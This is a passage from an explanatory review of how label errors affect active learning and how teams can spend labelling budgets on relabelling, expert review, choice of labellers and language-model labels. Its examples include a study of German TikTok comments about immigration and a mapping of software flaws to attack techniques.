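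### Expert adjudication

The most thorough check is to have experts examine each doubtful example and settle on an answer. Zhai and colleagues did this for Humanity's Last Exam in stages. Outside specialists reviewed each question, answer and worked solution. Several language models attempted the question eight times, which flagged answers they could not reproduce. Internal experts then decided whether the question could be kept unchanged. For questions that seemed repairable, two independent teams each proposed a correction, and internal experts chose between the corrections or combined them. The team published the 689 questions that remained uncertain as a separate group, noting the expertise each would need.

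Experts are slow and do not always agree. The reviewers of ImageNet initially disagreed on 23% of the images and had to settle these together. Reading another opinion first can also sway an expert's judgment. Jin and Zhu's reviewers read an AI agent's report on each suspicious query before they judged it, and they accepted 83% of the agent's warnings on BIRD and 89% on Spider. Persuasive reports could explain some of that acceptance, although two people assessed every case separately and ran test queries on the database.

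Running queries brings in evidence from outside the group of labellers. The statistical checks above all compare labels with other labels, or with models that learned from labels, so an error that everyone shares can pass them all. Jin and Zhu caught such errors by looking up what K-12 means, consulting official guidance on how to calculate a patient's age, and checking what the columns of a database contained. In six cases, a wrong query happened to return the right result, so they added records to the database until the wrong and correct queries returned different results.

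## Spending a labelling budget when the chosen examples are ambiguous

A comment that confuses a filter often confuses people too. Active learning sends labellers many such comments, so label errors collect in the examples that are meant to teach the model most. Suppose labellers are right about 95% of clear comments and 70% of difficult ones, where a difficult comment still has a correct answer. If 10% of a random sample is difficult, the share of wrong labels is

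$$0.9 \times 0.05 + 0.1 \times 0.30 = 7.5\%$$

If 80% of the comments that the acquisition function selects are difficult, it is

$$0.2 \times 0.05 + 0.8 \times 0.30 = 25\%$$

A team that had measured the labellers' accuracy on a random sample would expect 45 errors in 600 labels but get 150, even though the labellers are as careful as before. BALD doesn't solve this problem. It should avoid comments that have no clear correct label, but these comments do have correct labels, which people often get wrong.

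### Do the extra errors cancel the gain?

Uy (2026), in *Hard Cases, Bad Labels*, tested this on three tables of measurements, from breast tumours, banknotes and a gamma-ray telescope. A linear classifier started with 20 correct labels and acquired 100 more, for examples chosen either at random or by smallest margin. In some runs, every new label was equally likely to be wrong. In others, the average error rate over the whole pool was the same, but errors were more likely near the class boundary, which a separate model located. Uy repeated each comparison 100 times.

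With correct labels, uncertainty sampling gave higher balanced accuracy than random selection, by an average of 1.1 to 1.8 points over the run. On the tumour data, errors near the boundary reduced this advantage by 0.8 to 1.3 points more than evenly spread errors did, at six of the eight error rates. On the other two datasets, the effects of the two kinds of error did not clearly differ. Uncertainty sampling still beat random selection on average on all three datasets, even with an expected error rate of 30%.

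Uy then compared runs whose selected labels contained about the same share of errors. Errors on difficult examples, those near the boundary, did not reliably do more harm than other errors, and on the telescope data they did less harm at two error rates.

Neural networks may cope less well with wrong labels. Forhad and Shi (2026), in *Deep Active Re-Labeling*, found that active learning beat random selection on images with correct labels but fell behind it when a moderate share of the labels was wrong. They attribute this to the strong influence that selected examples have on the decision boundary, though memorisation of the wrong labels could also contribute. Their simulated errors were equally likely on every image, whereas in a real project the selected examples would probably have more errors than the rest.

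### More examples or more votes

A team that can afford 600 labels could label 600 comments once, or label 200 comments three times and take the majority. If each labeller is right with probability $p$ and they err independently, the majority of three is right with probability

$$q = p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$$

The majority of three votes is correct for 78.4% of difficult comments and 99.3% of clear ones. The team could also skip the third vote whenever the first two agree, which gives the same accuracy for less money. The table assumes that 80% of the comments are difficult.

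| | Comments labelled | Wrong labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote each | 600 | 150 (25%) | 450 |
| Three votes each | 200 | about 35 (17%) | about 165 |
| Third vote only to break a tie | about 255 | about 44 (17%) | about 210 |

Repeated votes produce a cleaner but much smaller training set. By the rough rule in the previous section, labels with an error rate of $\varepsilon$ are worth $(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as much as correct ones. The 600 single labels are worth about 150 correct ones, and the 200 majority labels about 85. So single labels should work better here, provided the model averages over the errors instead of memorising them.

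Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008), in *Get Another Label?*, found that relabelling the same examples helped more in some cases and labelling new ones helped more in others. They simulated labellers on 12 datasets and trained decision trees, which classify examples through a series of tests. One task was to tell edible mushrooms from poisonous ones. With 100 mushrooms and labellers who were right 60% of the time, further votes on the same mushrooms improved the model more than labels for new ones. With 50 mushrooms and 80% accuracy, new mushrooms were better, because repeated votes soon corrected most of the labels and 50 mushrooms were too few to learn from even with perfect labels.

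The choice also depends on the cost of the examples, which can be high for medical scans, for instance. If an example costs three times as much as a vote on its label, one example with five votes costs the same as two examples with one vote each. At that price and 60% accuracy, five votes per example gave better models than one vote on 11 of the 12 datasets and tied on the other.

Flexible models benefit more from repeated votes because they can fit individual labelling errors. *To Re(label), or Not To Re(label)* (Lin, Mausam and Weld, 2014) reports simulations in which logistic regression did best with single labels, while decision trees did better with repeated ones. Repetition helped most when labellers were moderately accurate, because three votes raise an accuracy of 75% to 84%, but raise 55% only to 57%.

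Larger budgets favoured single labels. When individual labels were 75% accurate and the model was a decision tree, repeated votes gave better results until the budget reached about 60,000 labels. After that, there were enough correct labels to outweigh the wrong ones. These experiments used randomly chosen examples and no neural networks. A deep network's flexibility would favour repeated votes, but Lin and colleagues warn that active selection could change the results considerably.

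### Choosing which labels to buy again

Giving every comment the same number of votes wastes money on the clear ones. But Sheng and colleagues found that buying more votes wherever people had disagreed eventually did worse than buying equal numbers for every comment. If labellers are right 60% of the time, a comment with 600 votes for "hostile" and 400 for "harmless" still looks disputed, although its correct label is almost certain. Three identical votes show no disagreement, but they may all be wrong.

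Sheng and colleagues instead estimated the probability that the current majority is wrong, given the number of votes on each side. Without any assumption about the labellers' accuracy, this is about 0.06 after three identical votes and 0.31 after a split of two to one. They combined it with the model's uncertainty:

$$S = \sqrt{S_{\text{votes}} \times S_{\text{model}}}, \qquad S_{\text{model}} = 0.5 - |\bar{p} - 0.5|$$

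Here $\bar{p}$ is the average probability that ten models give to one of the two classes. If $\bar{p}$ is 0.5, a comment with votes split two to one scores 0.40 and one with three identical votes scores 0.18. The table shows accuracy averaged over the 12 datasets and the whole labelling process, with labellers who were right 60% of the time.

| Where the next votes go | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
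| Examples with the fewest votes | 73.7% |
| Examples whose majority is most doubtful | 76.4% |
| Examples the models are least certain about | 78.8% |
| Highest combined score | 79.5% |

The combined score beat equal numbers of votes on every dataset. Model uncertainty alone did worse than equal numbers on two of them.

This rule can only choose among examples that already have labels. In *Re-Active Learning*, Lin, Mausam and Weld (2016) wanted a single rule that could pick either an unlabelled example or a labelled one. They found that ordinary uncertainty sampling fails badly at this because it gets stuck on the same example. Suppose the model is least certain about a comment that already has several votes for "hostile". Another vote will probably leave the majority label unchanged, so the model stays the same and the rule selects that comment again.

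Their alternative, impact sampling, estimates how much a new vote could change the model:

1. Retrain the model as if the comment's label were "hostile", and again as if it were "harmless".
2. For each version, count how many predictions on a sample of other comments would change.
3. If it would take several more votes to reverse the comment's current majority, divide the change by that number.
4. Score the comment by the larger of the two results, and buy a vote for the comment with the highest score.

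Step 3 matters because a single vote can't overturn a majority of two to none. If reversing that majority would take three votes and change 6% of predictions, the comment scores 2%. A comment with many identical votes scores close to zero, which prevents the loop.

Impact sampling clearly beat uncertainty sampling in simulations with 25% label errors. Lin and colleagues also tested it on stored labels from people. It was significantly better at finding sentences that state where someone was born, but its lead on photographs of galaxies could have been due to chance. Choosing 1,000 sentences took over seven hours, compared with about three and a half minutes for uncertainty sampling, even though the program considered only seven candidates at a time and used a simple classifier. Impact sampling retrains the classifier twice for every candidate, which would be impractical with a large network.

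Newer methods avoid the retraining. Cleanlab's *ActiveLab* scores examples by how well their labellers agree and how trustworthy each labeller has been, compared with the trained model. Forhad and Shi set aside part of the budget for relabelling and use a second classifier, built on the network's features, to find suspicious labels. Their method first rechecks examples close to the decision boundary, then gradually shifts to examples whose labels differ from those of similar ones. They tested it on handwritten digits with simulated confusions between pairs such as 1 and 7:

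| Use of the budget | Accuracy after 25 rounds | Accuracy after 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| New examples only | 47.9% | 70.1% |
| Some relabelling, at random | 58.4% | 74.2% |
| Some relabelling, by ActiveLab | 72.8% | 83.7% |
| Some relabelling, by Forhad and Shi's method | 68.2% | 84.9% |

Any relabelling was better than none, and choosing what to relabel helped much more than relabelling at random. The two best methods differed only slightly, and which one was ahead changed during the run.

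Forhad and Shi argue that asking the same person again is equivalent to asking several people. That holds in their simulation, where each answer is drawn independently, but a labeller who thinks K-12 leaves out kindergarten will make the same mistake twice. Second opinions should therefore come from someone else. Some errors may be too difficult for anyone available to correct. *DALL* (2026) describes a method by Bernhardt and colleagues that ranks examples for relabelling by both their estimated label error and how difficult they are to relabel.

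### Choosing the labeller

Sending difficult comments to more accurate labellers can reduce errors without buying extra votes. Suppose a few labellers label 90% of difficult comments correctly. If they handle the 480 difficult comments among the 600 selected, the total number of wrong labels falls from 150 to 54. The project has to identify these labellers, and they will probably cost more.

Yan, Fung and colleagues argued early on, in *Active Learning from Multiple Knowledge Sources*, that an active learning system should choose the labeller as well as the example. The best-informed labeller is sometimes the user. Yang, Drake and colleagues (2018), in *Leveraging Crowdsourcing Data For Deep Active Learning*, worked on Amazon's voice assistant Alexa, which can ask "do you want to shop?" when its interpretation of a request is uncertain. The user knows the answer, but may ignore the question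 or reply carelessly, and each user answers only a few questions.

Methods such as Dawid-Skene need a fair number of labels from each person to estimate their reliability. Yang and colleagues dealt with sparse answers by looking for patterns of expertise that many users share. Their system uses the model's uncertainty to choose the request and the estimated expertise to choose the person. In their experiments, it needed fewer labels than the methods they compared it with.

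*Active Learning with Imperfect Labels* (2025) describes a method that also limits how much label noise a batch may contain. It buys only one label per example, so if it picks the wrong labeller, nobody catches the mistake. The evaluation based its error rates on real crowd workers' behaviour, but a model generated most of the labels.

### Disagreement that more votes will not settle

All these rules treat disagreement as error. If people sincerely split 50 to 50 over a comment, the score from *Get Another Label?* stays at its maximum of 0.5 even after 100 votes, as long as the model correctly predicts the split, so following the rule would mean buying more votes for a comment that has no single answer. Limiting the votes per example, as Forhad and Shi do with a maximum of three relabellings, controls the cost but doesn't separate ambiguous comments from badly labelled ones.

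Gruber and colleagues propose making that separation part of active learning. They divide the differences between labels into errors and legitimate variation, and work out what the second kind would change at each stage:

- Training and testing should compare the model's probabilities with the distribution of people's answers, because there may be no single correct class.
- The acquisition function should not treat high entropy as a sign that the model needs a label, and should be able to request several labels for one example.
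- The system should choose who answers, since a different person may legitimately give a different label.
- Someone has to check label quality without treating every unusual answer as a mistake.

For the acquisition function, they point to a method by Baumler and colleagues, which trains a separate model to predict how much people will disagree and selects the examples where that prediction differs most from the main model's uncertainty. Suppose the filter gives each of two comments a 0.5 probability of being hostile. If people are likely to split evenly on the first, the filter's uncertainty is appropriate and another label would add little. If people are likely to split 95 to 5 on the second, the filter's entropy is 0.69 nats and theirs is 0.20, and the gap of 0.49 makes that comment worth labelling. The method can also select comments that plain uncertainty sampling would ignore, such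 as one that the filter is 99% sure about but on which people are likely to split evenly.

The disagreement model needs examples with several labels each, which a new project doesn't have. It could also learn to predict carelessness along with sincere disagreement. Gruber and colleagues note that most existing methods treat all variation in labels as either noise or legitimate. To tell carelessness from disagreement, they cite work by Weber-Genzel and colleagues, who collected an explanation with each label and then a second round of judgements on whether it was valid. This takes much more of the labellers' time. Gruber and colleagues present their proposal as a framework and have not tested it as a complete system.

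### Two trials with security analysts

Chung, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Maximizing Information Gain in Privacy-Aware Active Learning of Email Anomalies*, tested active learning with human labellers. Ten security analysts at a financial company looked for emails in which employees might be leaking data. For privacy reasons, the analysts saw the subject lines and attachment names but not the contents. Another team with full access provided the correct answers.

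In the first trial, each analyst labelled 20 emails a day for eight days. Three analysts each trained a model alone, two exchanged models halfway through, and five trained one model together. The area under the precision-recall curve was 0.73 to 0.81 for the models trained by one person, 0.65 and 0.69 for the exchanged models, and 0.72 for the group's model.

Chung and colleagues conclude that one skilled analyst is better than a mixed group. The evidence is thin, because the study had only one group, and its model was nearly as good as two of the three trained by individuals. The voting rule may also have hurt the group's model, because two votes out of five were enough to label an email suspicious. If each analyst wrongly flagged 20% of harmless emails, independently of the others, the group would wrongly flag 26%.

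The second trial tested whether it helps to select emails that the model is unsure about but people are sure about. Analysts rated their confidence after labelling each email. The new acquisition function then favoured emails that were varied, that the model was uncertain about, and that were similar to those the analysts had labelled confidently. Its F1 score was about 10% higher than that of a similar method without the confidence term. However, the analysts did not give significantly more correct labels, so the gain may have come mainly from the choice of emails.

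The analysts' confidence fell over the ten rounds, and by the end it was about the same with both methods. The model had presumably learned the cases that people found easy. Chung and colleagues suggest ending the process when confidence drops below a threshold.

But the more confident analysts tended to give fewer correct labels. Across all ten, the correlation between confidence and correct labels was −0.55, and the analysts whose models did best gave more correct labels and were less confident than the others. A rule that favours confident answers could therefore select examples that weak labellers get wrong without noticing. Chung and colleagues recommend testing analysts, and perhaps training them, before the project starts.

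### "Unsure", skipped examples and experts

Letting people answer "unsure" or skip an example has the same weakness, because it removes errors only if labellers know when they are likely to be wrong. Suppose they skip half of the 480 difficult comments. If they mostly skip the ones they would have got wrong, their error rate on the other 240 might fall from 30% to 15%, and 42 of the 360 remaining labels would be wrong, or about 12%. If their doubts are unrelated to their mistakes, 78 of the 360 would be wrong, or about 22%.

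Developers then have to decide how to handle the "unsure" answers in training. The simplest option is to leave those comments out. Developers must also remove them from the pool, or the model, which is still uncertain about them, will select them again. The filter then trains on few difficult comments, and if developers drop such comments from the test set too, they won't see the effect.

Another option is to turn "unsure" into a soft label of 0.5 for each class. This suits a comment on which people split evenly. But if the comment has a correct answer that the labeller didn't know, the soft label trains the filter to remain uncertain when it could have learned the answer. If "unsure" is recorded separately from the class labels, developers can decide later how to use it. They could also use these answers to train the filter to pass similar comments to a moderator instead of classifying them.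 Gruber and colleagues describe earlier work that used disagreement between labellers in this way.

Comments that do have a correct answer can go to an expert. Suppose an expert costs four times as much as a crowd worker and is right 95% of the time, and the project asks the expert only when two crowd workers disagree. With the same mix of comments, labelling each comment costs as much as about 3.4 crowd labels on average, so a budget of 600 crowd labels covers about 175 comments. About 16 of the final labels will be wrong, compared with 35 out of 200 when three crowd workers vote.

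A project can save more by predicting when it needs an expert. Lin and colleagues describe a method by Zhang and Chaudhuri that trains a classifier to predict which examples a cheap labeller and an expert would label differently, and sends only those to the expert. To train this classifier, the project first has to pay both to label some of the same examples.

An expert who checks only the comments on which the two crowd workers disagree will miss those on which both make the same mistake. In the example above, these account for about 13 of the 16 remaining errors. The expert would find some of them by also checking a random sample of the comments on which the workers agreed.

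## Language models as labellers in place of people

Labels from a language model cost far less than labels from people. In the TikTok study, Hakimi and colleagues paid about eight cents for each comment that crowd workers labelled and about a tenth of a cent for each one that GPT-5.2 labelled. At that price a team can have the model label its whole pool instead of using active learning to choose which examples to label.

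### The TikTok comparison in full

The study began with 277,902 German comments from the accounts of six political parties. A language model, Llama 3.3, discarded those that did not concern immigration, which left a pool of 25,974. Six crowd workers labelled 5,000 of these as hostile or not hostile to immigrants. The 1,200 comments labelled by three or six people became the gold set, and the other 3,800, with one label each, were used for training. GPT-5.2 labelled the whole pool, and so did Qwen3.5, which the team could run on its own hardware.

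Hakimi and colleagues then trained classifiers under seven conditions, starting from four small pretrained language models and repeating every run with ten random seeds. The table gives macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two classes, where 1 is perfect. The active learning rows use entropy.

| Training labels | Cost | German BERT | ModernGBERT | GBERT | XLM-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
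| 530 human, random | $44 | 0.695 | 0.677 | 0.690 | 0.702 |
| 530 human, active learning | $44 | 0.714 | 0.703 | 0.706 | 0.704 |
| 530 GPT-5.2, random | $0.57 | 0.713 | 0.699 | 0.701 | 0.703 |
| 530 GPT-5.2, active learning | $0.57 | 0.713 | 0.714 | 0.720 | 0.677 |
| 3,800 human | $316 | 0.740 | 0.726 | 0.735 | 0.725 |
| 3,800 GPT-5.2 | $4 | 0.736 | 0.760 | 0.736 | 0.724 |
| 24,774 GPT-5.2 | $28 | 0.718 | 0.771 | 0.759 | 0.752 |

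Three of the four classifiers did better when trained on 24,774 GPT-5.2 labels than on human labels, while German BERT did worse. Much of the gain came from the number of labels, since with 3,800 from each source the results were about equal on every classifier except ModernGBERT. Qwen3.5's labels were roughly level with human ones even at full scale. The ranking of GPT-5.2 and human labels stayed the same when the team scored the classifiers against the spread of people's votes instead of the majority.

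The cost comparison somewhat overstates the saving from using the model. The $316 is calculated as if every comment cost the same, but the training comments needed one judgement each and the gold comments needed three or six. Counted by judgement, the human training labels cost about $194, or seven times as much as the model's. A project that switches to model labels still has to pay for its gold set, which cost about $222 by the same count, so its total bill would fall from $416 to about $250.

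None of the four acquisition functions reliably beat random selection, whoever supplied the labels. Entropy came closest, with an average lead of about 0.01 over the learning curve. Active learning tends to help most when relevant examples are rare, so it might have done better if Llama had not already removed nine in ten comments from the pool. Even a clear gain would have been poor value here, since 530 human labels cost more than GPT-5.2's labels for the entire pool.

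### Two questions instead of one

In a pilot, ten crowd workers answered a single question, whether a comment was anti-immigrant. Their agreement was very poor, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.175, because they drew the line between criticising a policy and attacking a group in different places. Hakimi and colleagues therefore split the question in two:

1. Does the comment refer to immigrants, refugees, foreigners or immigration policy?
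2. Does it portray these groups negatively?

A comment counts as hostile only if both answers are yes. In one comment, the writer said they were a foreigner who had never been unemployed or received a cent. All six workers answered yes to the first question and no to the second.

With the new format, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.49 on a set of 200 comments. The format may not be the only reason for this result, because the workers were also new and the team had dropped two of the eight it recruited, one for failing attention checks and the other for disagreeing with everyone else.

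The model's labels also improved when it answered two questions instead of one. People labelled 5,000 comments and called 22.8% of them hostile. GPT-5.2 called 40.0% of the same comments hostile with one question and 28.1% with two, and its agreement with people rose from 76.0% to 82.6%. The change was largest for comments about welfare, where the share it called hostile fell from 62% to 34%, compared with 33% for people. With one question, the model had tended to call any comment hostile if it combined immigration vocabulary with a negative tone, even if the target was the government.

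But the two prompts also differed in their definitions. The one-question prompt instructed the model to count opposition to immigration policies as anti-immigrant, so some of the excess came from following that instruction. According to the study's abstract, model labels are better than human ones only with the two-question format, but the results support this less clearly. With 3,800 labels, the two-question format gave scores 0.02 to 0.05 higher than the one-question format. With the whole pool, the difference was at most 0.021, and one-question labels also gave higher scores than human labels for three of the four classifiers.

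A model can apply a label about as often as people do and still disagree with them about individual comments. On 38 comments about Islam, GPT-5.2 with two questions called 63% hostile and people called 66% hostile, but they agreed on only half of the comments.

### Confident errors and border control

Classifiers trained on language models' labels were more often highly confident in their errors than classifiers trained on human labels. Confidence was above 0.9 in 2–14% of a classifier's errors after training on human labels, compared with 11–30% after training on GPT-5.2's labels and 21–39% after training on Qwen3.5's. If moderators reviewed only the comments on which a filter's confidence was 0.9 or less, they would miss 14% of the errors made by a ModernGBERT filter trained on human labels and 30% of those made by one trained on GPT-5.2's.

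Hakimi and colleagues attribute this to the use of model labels, since it appeared with both models and both question formats. But the comparison used 3,800 human labels and 24,774 model labels, and the larger training set could also have raised confidence. One model also probably labels more consistently than six people with different standards, which would tend to make a classifier more confident. Temperature scaling would lower the filter's confidence scores, but with two classes it would not change which comments the filter is most confident about, so a team that can review only the least certain 10% would still miss the same errors.

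Every model also over-flagged comments about border control. People labelled 33% of 51 such comments hostile, while GPT-5.2 labelled 82% hostile and Qwen3.5 88%. Many of the flagged comments were aimed at politicians, such as a question about who caused the events of 2015. This had a negligible effect on the overall score because the test set contained only about 11 of these comments. It would matter much more on a site where people mainly discuss borders.

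The guidelines may be part of the cause. They list demands for stricter borders as a sign of hostility, and the models may have applied that rule more literally than people did. People also hardly agreed with each other on this topic, so the majority label is a weak standard here.

### Several models in the active learning loop

Different models make different mistakes, so combining them should give better labels. Qi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Next Generation Active Learning*, replaced the labeller in the active learning loop with five language models small enough to run on one graphics card:

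1. An acquisition function selects 50 texts.
2. Each language model labels every text several times and gives a score for each class.
3. A small combining model, trained on 50 examples with known labels, turns all these outputs into one label.
4. If the classifier from the previous round predicted a different class, the new label counts only half as much in training.
5. If all five models give a class a probability below 0.001, training penalises the classifier for considering that class.

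The table shows how often the labels were right.

| | Best single model | Vote of all five | Trained combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 83.5% | 82.5% | 88.9% |
| Film reviews | 95.0% | 94.2% | 95.4% |
| Types of question | 76.8% | 73.2% | 80.4% |
| Medical abstracts | 73.1% | 68.0% | 77.7% |

A simple vote was always worse than the best single model, but no single model was best on all four datasets. The trained combination beat both the vote and the best single model. Classifiers trained on its labels came close to those trained on the datasets' original labels, and did better on film reviews.

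The method still needs the 50 starting labels, although Qi and colleagues describe it as free of human labelling. They also tuned the combining model on validation sets, the smallest of which held 452 labelled examples. All four datasets have been public for years, so the language models' training data may have included some of the answers. The TikTok study is the stronger test because its comments were newly collected.

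### A task on which expert labels were better

Model labels did not help in a project that needed specialist knowledge. In *Mapping CVEs to MITRE ATT&CK Techniques*, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026) trained a classifier to read descriptions of software flaws and suggest which attack techniques each flaw makes possible. Security analysts had labelled 1,207 flaws. The best language model the team could run itself, a version of Qwen3.5, had an F1 score of 0.39 against the analysts' labels, slightly below the 0.41 of the classifier its labels were supposed to improve.

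The table shows the effect of adding its labels. The middle column is the share of the analysts' techniques that appear among the classifier's top five suggestions. Macro-F1 gives every technique equal weight, so it is sensitive to rare ones.

| Training data | Found in top five | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 243 expert-labelled flaws | 55.6% | 0.114 |
| 972 expert-labelled flaws | 67.3% | 0.177 |
| 972 expert-labelled and 297 model-labelled | 65.5% | 0.169 |
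| 972 expert-labelled and 984 model-labelled | 65.1% | 0.151 |

More expert labels kept improving the classifier, but labels from the language model gave no reliable gain. They also made the classifier worse at rare techniques, even though getting more labels for those was the main reason for trying the model. A stronger model might have done better, and Bonhomme and Dulaunoy note that analysts often agree with each other only about this well.

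The team reached this result on its third attempt. In a single training run, model labels appeared to do harm. Across five runs with different seeds, the labels then appeared to give a small but consistent benefit, which disappeared when the team repeated the experiment. The findings changed because, after each run, the team had picked the best of 40 saved versions of the classifier using the same 119 test examples as for the final score. Luck in picking a version could change the result by about five percentage points, more than the effect under study. For the figures in the table, the team picked the version using separate examples.

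This result may differ from the TikTok result because the model's labels here were much less accurate and only doubled the training set. In the TikTok case, GPT-5.2's labels matched people's on more than 80% of comments and increased the training set more than sixfold.

### Having people check some of the labels

Many projects combine labels from models and people. According to *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026), they usually have a model label everything and then send the labels with the lowest confidence to people. The paper cites an earlier study in which this reduced costs by 50 to 96%.

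In *HyPAC*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe a system that gives easy examples to a fast model, harder ones to a slower reasoning model and the most uncertain to a human expert. It sets the two cut-offs between these groups so that the overall error rate stays below a chosen limit with high probability. In their experiments, this reduced the cost of labelling by 78.5%. *The Differential Reasoning Router* (2026) describes a similar three-way design used by an online shop. The shop treats its reviewers' answers as correct, although according to the paper they can be inconsistent.

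*Double Triangle Annotation* cites research in which showing checkers a model's label made them more confident and more likely to accept it, but no faster. Its own design shows them two conflicting labels, so there is no single suggestion to accept. *IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026) hid the model labels completely for a dataset on whether company reports follow accounting rules. Three models labelled 20,000 items, and people labelled the 8,839 on which the models disagreed.

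Nobody checked the 11,161 items on which all three models agreed. If the models had made the same mistake on 3% of these, about 335 wrong labels would have gone into the training set unnoticed. The border control comments show how this could happen. GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5 both flagged more than 80% of these comments, so a project that reviewed only their disagreements would have sent few of them to people.

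A random sample can catch some of these shared errors. Wang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Hard Labels*, use one to correct statistics computed from model labels, such as the share of hostile comments on a platform. They replace each label with

$$\tilde{Y}_i = g_i + \frac{S_i}{\pi_i}\,(Y_i - g_i)$$

where $g_i$ is the model's label or probability, $Y_i$ is the human label, $S_i$ is 1 if a person labelled the example and 0 otherwise, and $\pi_i$ is the chance that the sample included it. Suppose a model flags 3,000 of 10,000 comments. People label a random 500, so $\pi_i$ is 0.05. They flag 120 of the 500, while the model flagged 150. Each of the 30 surplus flags stands for 20 comments, so the corrected total is 3,000 − 600 = 2,400, or 24%.

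Wang and Li tested this on three datasets with three models. Using the model's probabilities for $g_i$ gave more accurate results than using its hard labels in all nine cases. A more elaborate version, which learns from the human sample how to predict people's labels, reduced error modestly, by 8 to 21% compared with the human sample alone. The human labels still determine what counts as correct. The correction applies to totals and trends and doesn't identify which of the other 9,500 labels are wrong, though a large gap would be a reason not to train on them.

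### What still rests on people

In the TikTok study, people decided what counts as hostility, supplied the gold set and provided the only evidence that every model was over-flagging border comments. The check on Llama's filter relied on another model instead. GPT-5.2 reviewed 500 of the discarded comments and found none about immigration, but this check could not have revealed a slang term for immigrants that both models fail to recognise.

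The gold set proved fairly reliable. An outside expert relabelled 120 of its comments without seeing the earlier labels and agreed with the crowd's majority on 88.3% of them, but with Qwen3.5 on only 75.8%. In 26 of the 29 cases where the expert and Qwen3.5 disagreed, the model had called the comment hostile.

#### The case that this role will shrink

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) argues that human labels should no longer be preferred automatically when people and models disagree. In the study, 13 models and three doctoral students followed the same instructions to label 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies. On the seven tasks where the students agreed most, the average agreement (alpha) among them was 0.61, and every model except the oldest had an alpha with the students between 0.47 and 0.64. On the other seven tasks,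 the students' alpha was 0.28, and the same models' alphas with them were between 0.29 and 0.44. Crowd workers agreed with the students less than the models did.

The models also disagreed with each other far more on texts the students disagreed about. Clearer instructions for one task raised the students' agreement from 0.27 to 0.64 and improved the results of most recent models. Nakamura and colleagues therefore suggest that people write the instructions, test them on a small random sample, and then review mainly the texts on which models disagree.

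Their comparison probably favours the models. The students were the researchers themselves, and they worked without training or discussion, so a trained team would have set a higher standard. Even if the models agree with each other as often as people do, they may all make the same errors.

Models can help experts correct their labels. In *Can LLMs Reliably Annotate Bioassay Metadata to Improve Data Readiness?* (2026), an expert had overlooked part of an official definition and changed a label after reading the models' reasoning. The models also found a probable error in a public database. *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions* (2025) reports that classifiers trained on model labels outperformed those trained on human gold labels, and attributes this to the models' consistency. However, consistent labels are easier to learn even when they are wrong.

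#### The case that it will not

Models seem to be better substitutes for crowd workers than for experts. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) cites a comparison of 11 models on 20 language tasks, in which the models' labels matched those of non-experts more closely than those of experts. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026) finds that models do not necessarily resolve the difficulties people have with evaluative language, and concludes that models should be checked against trained people on every new task.

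Small errors can also matter more than one would expect from agreement figures. Romberg and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which model labels led to wrong statistical conclusions in over a third of cases. In their own survey, 94% of respondents who had experienced a shortage of labelled data still called it a limiting factor, and only 30% thought generating training data with a model was a workable solution for their tasks. The survey predates GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5, so it is weak evidence about current models.

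Better models will probably weaken the accuracy argument for human labellers. Models may also soon write most of the instructions, since GPT-5.5 has already helped Nakamura and colleagues draft theirs. But whether a demand for stricter borders counts as hostility towards immigrants is a policy choice, which greater accuracy cannot settle. If a model makes that choice, the people who run the filter still have to decide whether to accept it, and they need examples labelled by people to see how it differs from their users' judgement.
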